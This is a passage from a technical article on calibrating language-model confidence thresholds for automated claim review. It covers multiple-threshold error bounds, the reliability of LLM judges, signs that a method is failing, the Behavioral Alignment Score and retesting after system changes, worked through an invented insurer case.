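The bound of 3/n holds for one threshold chosen in advance. A user who tries twenty thresholds on the same answers and keeps the best-looking one will tend to pick one that did well partly by chance. As a basic precaution, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) takes the lowest threshold that reaches 75% accuracy on one set of graded answers, then measures accuracy on another set. The first set can't test the threshold, because the threshold was chosen to give at least 75% accuracy on it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that even a published rule for controlling the error rate can choose a threshold that misses the target in the wider population.

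*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure for this check that comes with a guarantee. The user lists the candidate thresholds before seeing any marks. For each threshold, the procedure counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then computes an upper bound on the error rate. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, it selects the one that accepts the most answers. If none qualifies, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable, and the user has to keep reviewing or find a better score.

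The procedure divides the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion by K to account for choosing among K thresholds. With twenty thresholds and a total risk of 5%, each bound can have only a 0.25% risk of being wrong. The bound for no errors in n answers then becomes 6/n, so a 2% target requires 300 answers instead of 150. The paper's algorithm leaves out this division and tries every observed score as a threshold, so a user who copies it doesn't get the theorem's guarantee.

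*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers the same adjustment, as well as the option of choosing the threshold on one set of graded answers and testing only that threshold on another. With 150 accepted answers for each step, this option needs 300 in total, as many as the adjusted bound needs for twenty thresholds.

Comparing methods on the same answers has the same effect as comparing thresholds. If the insurer tests stated confidence, the two-sample score and the corrected score together, each bound is allowed only a third of the total risk of being wrong, and a 2% target takes about 205 answers without an error. The insurer can't test the correction on the same answers used to fit it.

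### Who marks the answers

Using a language model to mark answers can make a bad method look adequate. Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 judge answers in a single call, without showing it the correct ones. It approved 38 to 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the answering model and the questions. When GPT-4.1 judged its own answers to exam questions, it approved 86% of the wrong ones. At that rate, the judge would flag only about 13 of the 90 errors accepted on the basis of stated confidence in the invented case. If it rejected no correct answers, the apparent error rate would be 1.4%, and the insurer would adopt a method that loses $72,000 compared with full review.

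A judge given the right answer has a much easier task, but its marks still need checking. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, compared 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones and found no disagreements. By the 3/n bound, up to 1.5% of the verdicts could still be wrong, which would take up most of a 2% error target. Sánchez reviewed 25 answers that an automatic marker had passed, without seeing its verdicts, and confirmed all 25, but notes that a false-pass rate of up to about 13% remained possible. When the target is strict, people should mark the answers above the threshold, and a second person should check any surprising errors in case the answer key is wrong.

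### Signs that a method is failing

A user can spot some failures before grading enough answers for a formal test. The simplest sign is that nearly all scores are in the top band, as GPT-5.6 Sol's were on the finance and insurance documents. In the invented case, the model gets 850 claims right. For 98% of the passing answers to be right, at most 867 can pass (850/0.98). But 900 pass on stated confidence, so at least 50 of those must be wrong, an error rate of at least 5.6%. The insurer can work this out from the model's overall accuracy without knowing which answers are wrong.

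Unanimous errors are a sign that more sampling won't help. The user can count how many of the graded wrong answers had full agreement. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that earlier research showed that such errors exist but not what share of all errors they make up, so the user can't take this figure from the literature. More samples can even make a majority vote less accurate. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins a majority 75% of the time with 11 samples and about 93% of the time with 51.

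Passing doubtful cases to a more expensive model instead of a person needs its own test. When Ding simulated this on hard science questions, using agreement to decide which ones to pass on, at most 36% of the final answers were right. Using the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini for every question did better, at 40%, because the larger model was no more accurate on these questions.

The third sign is that scores move when the user rewords the prompt. The user can check for this by running the same cases with two equivalent prompts and counting how many cross the threshold. Ghosh and colleagues set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for calling stated confidence a stable property of the model, and none of the formats they compared came close. In the invented case, a 2% error rate allows ten errors among 500 claims that skip review. If rewording moved 40 of the 1,000 claims across the threshold,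 the number of decisions that depend on wording would be four times the number of errors allowed. Keeping the prompt fixed keeps the test valid, but the confidence scores of claims near the threshold would still contain little information.

### Scores that weight errors by their cost

Expected calibration error and AUROC don't account for how harmful an error is. Wu and colleagues propose the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which does. For a user with threshold t, acting on a right answer earns 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining (here, sending the answer to review) earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

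At the insurer's threshold of 98%, a wrong answer loses 49 points. Stated confidence therefore gets 810 − 90 × 49 = −3,600 points, the two-sample score gets −750 and the corrected score gets +250. One point is worth one $20 review, so compared with reviewing everything, stated confidence loses $72,000, the two-sample score loses $15,000 and the corrected score saves $5,000.

Someone comparing models for general use doesn't know each user's costs, so BAS averages the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence s passes every threshold up to s. A right answer therefore earns s, and a wrong one earns

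−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

| Confidence | BAS if right | BAS if wrong | Brier penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | −5.91 | 0.998 |

The Brier score penalises a wrong answer at 99% confidence almost the same as one at 99.9%, while BAS penalises the second much more heavily. BAS is still a proper score because, for stated confidence s and probability p of being correct, its average, s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), is highest when s = p.

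BAS also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Suppose a model gives one right and one wrong answer. If it states 99.9% confidence in both, its Brier score is 0.50 and its BAS is −2.45. If it states 0.1% confidence in both, its Brier score is still 0.50, but its BAS is very close to zero, because almost every user would send both answers to review.

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models for their confidence on three sets of questions. On medical exam questions, all twelve had a positive BAS, from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, all twelve scores were negative, so on average over the thresholds a user would have done better to ignore the models. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same ECE on SimpleQA (0.681 and 0.688) and ranked their answers about equally well, but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence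 close to 100%.

Asking for three guesses raised Llama's BAS to −0.25, and correcting its scores with isotonic regression raised it to 0.02. The corrected scores were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.015, but a BAS so close to zero means they would give users almost no benefit. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, 50 graded answers improved BAS as much as 1,000 did. Recalibrating a score can therefore take far fewer graded answers than showing that it meets a 98% threshold.

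BAS has two weaknesses as a test for one particular use. First, its largest penalty depends on where confidence is capped. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which makes the penalty 8.2 points. A cap of 99% would make it 3.6. Second, as King and colleagues warn, one wrong result with near-certain confidence can dominate the whole score.

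BAS's other weakness is that it puts only 2% of its weight on thresholds above 98%. Wu and colleagues offer a version for safety-critical uses that weights each threshold t by 3t². This version widens the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on the medical questions from 0.06 to 0.13, but still puts only 6% of the weight above 98%. BAS is useful for choosing which models to test. A user who knows the costs should then calculate the points at their own threshold, as in the insurer's case.

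### Repeating the test after a change

A method needs a new test when the model version, prompt wording or settings change. Mouzouni ran GPT-5 mini without extended thinking and with a limit of 512 output tokens, and the model was less accurate than the older GPT-4.1 on all five sets of questions. The guarantee in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* covers the whole system as tested, including the steps that convert answers to a standard form. Without a record of the versions used, a user can't tell whether the system has changed since the test. Ding had no such record for the students' samples and had to repeat part of the study with known versions.

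Saving the test cases with their correct answers makes the next test less work, because only the new model's answers need marking. But the cases stop being a fair test if the user keeps adjusting the prompt to do well on them, so some should be new each time.

The mix of cases can also change even if the system doesn't. The insurer could check for this by reviewing a random 5% of the claims that pass. Since 500 of every 1,000 claims pass, this would add 25 reviews and cost $500, a tenth of what the corrected score saves. If the error rate jumped from 1% to 10%, those 25 reviews would have a 93% chance of finding at least one error. A rise from 1% to 3% would also make the method unprofitable, but detecting it could take thousands of claims.
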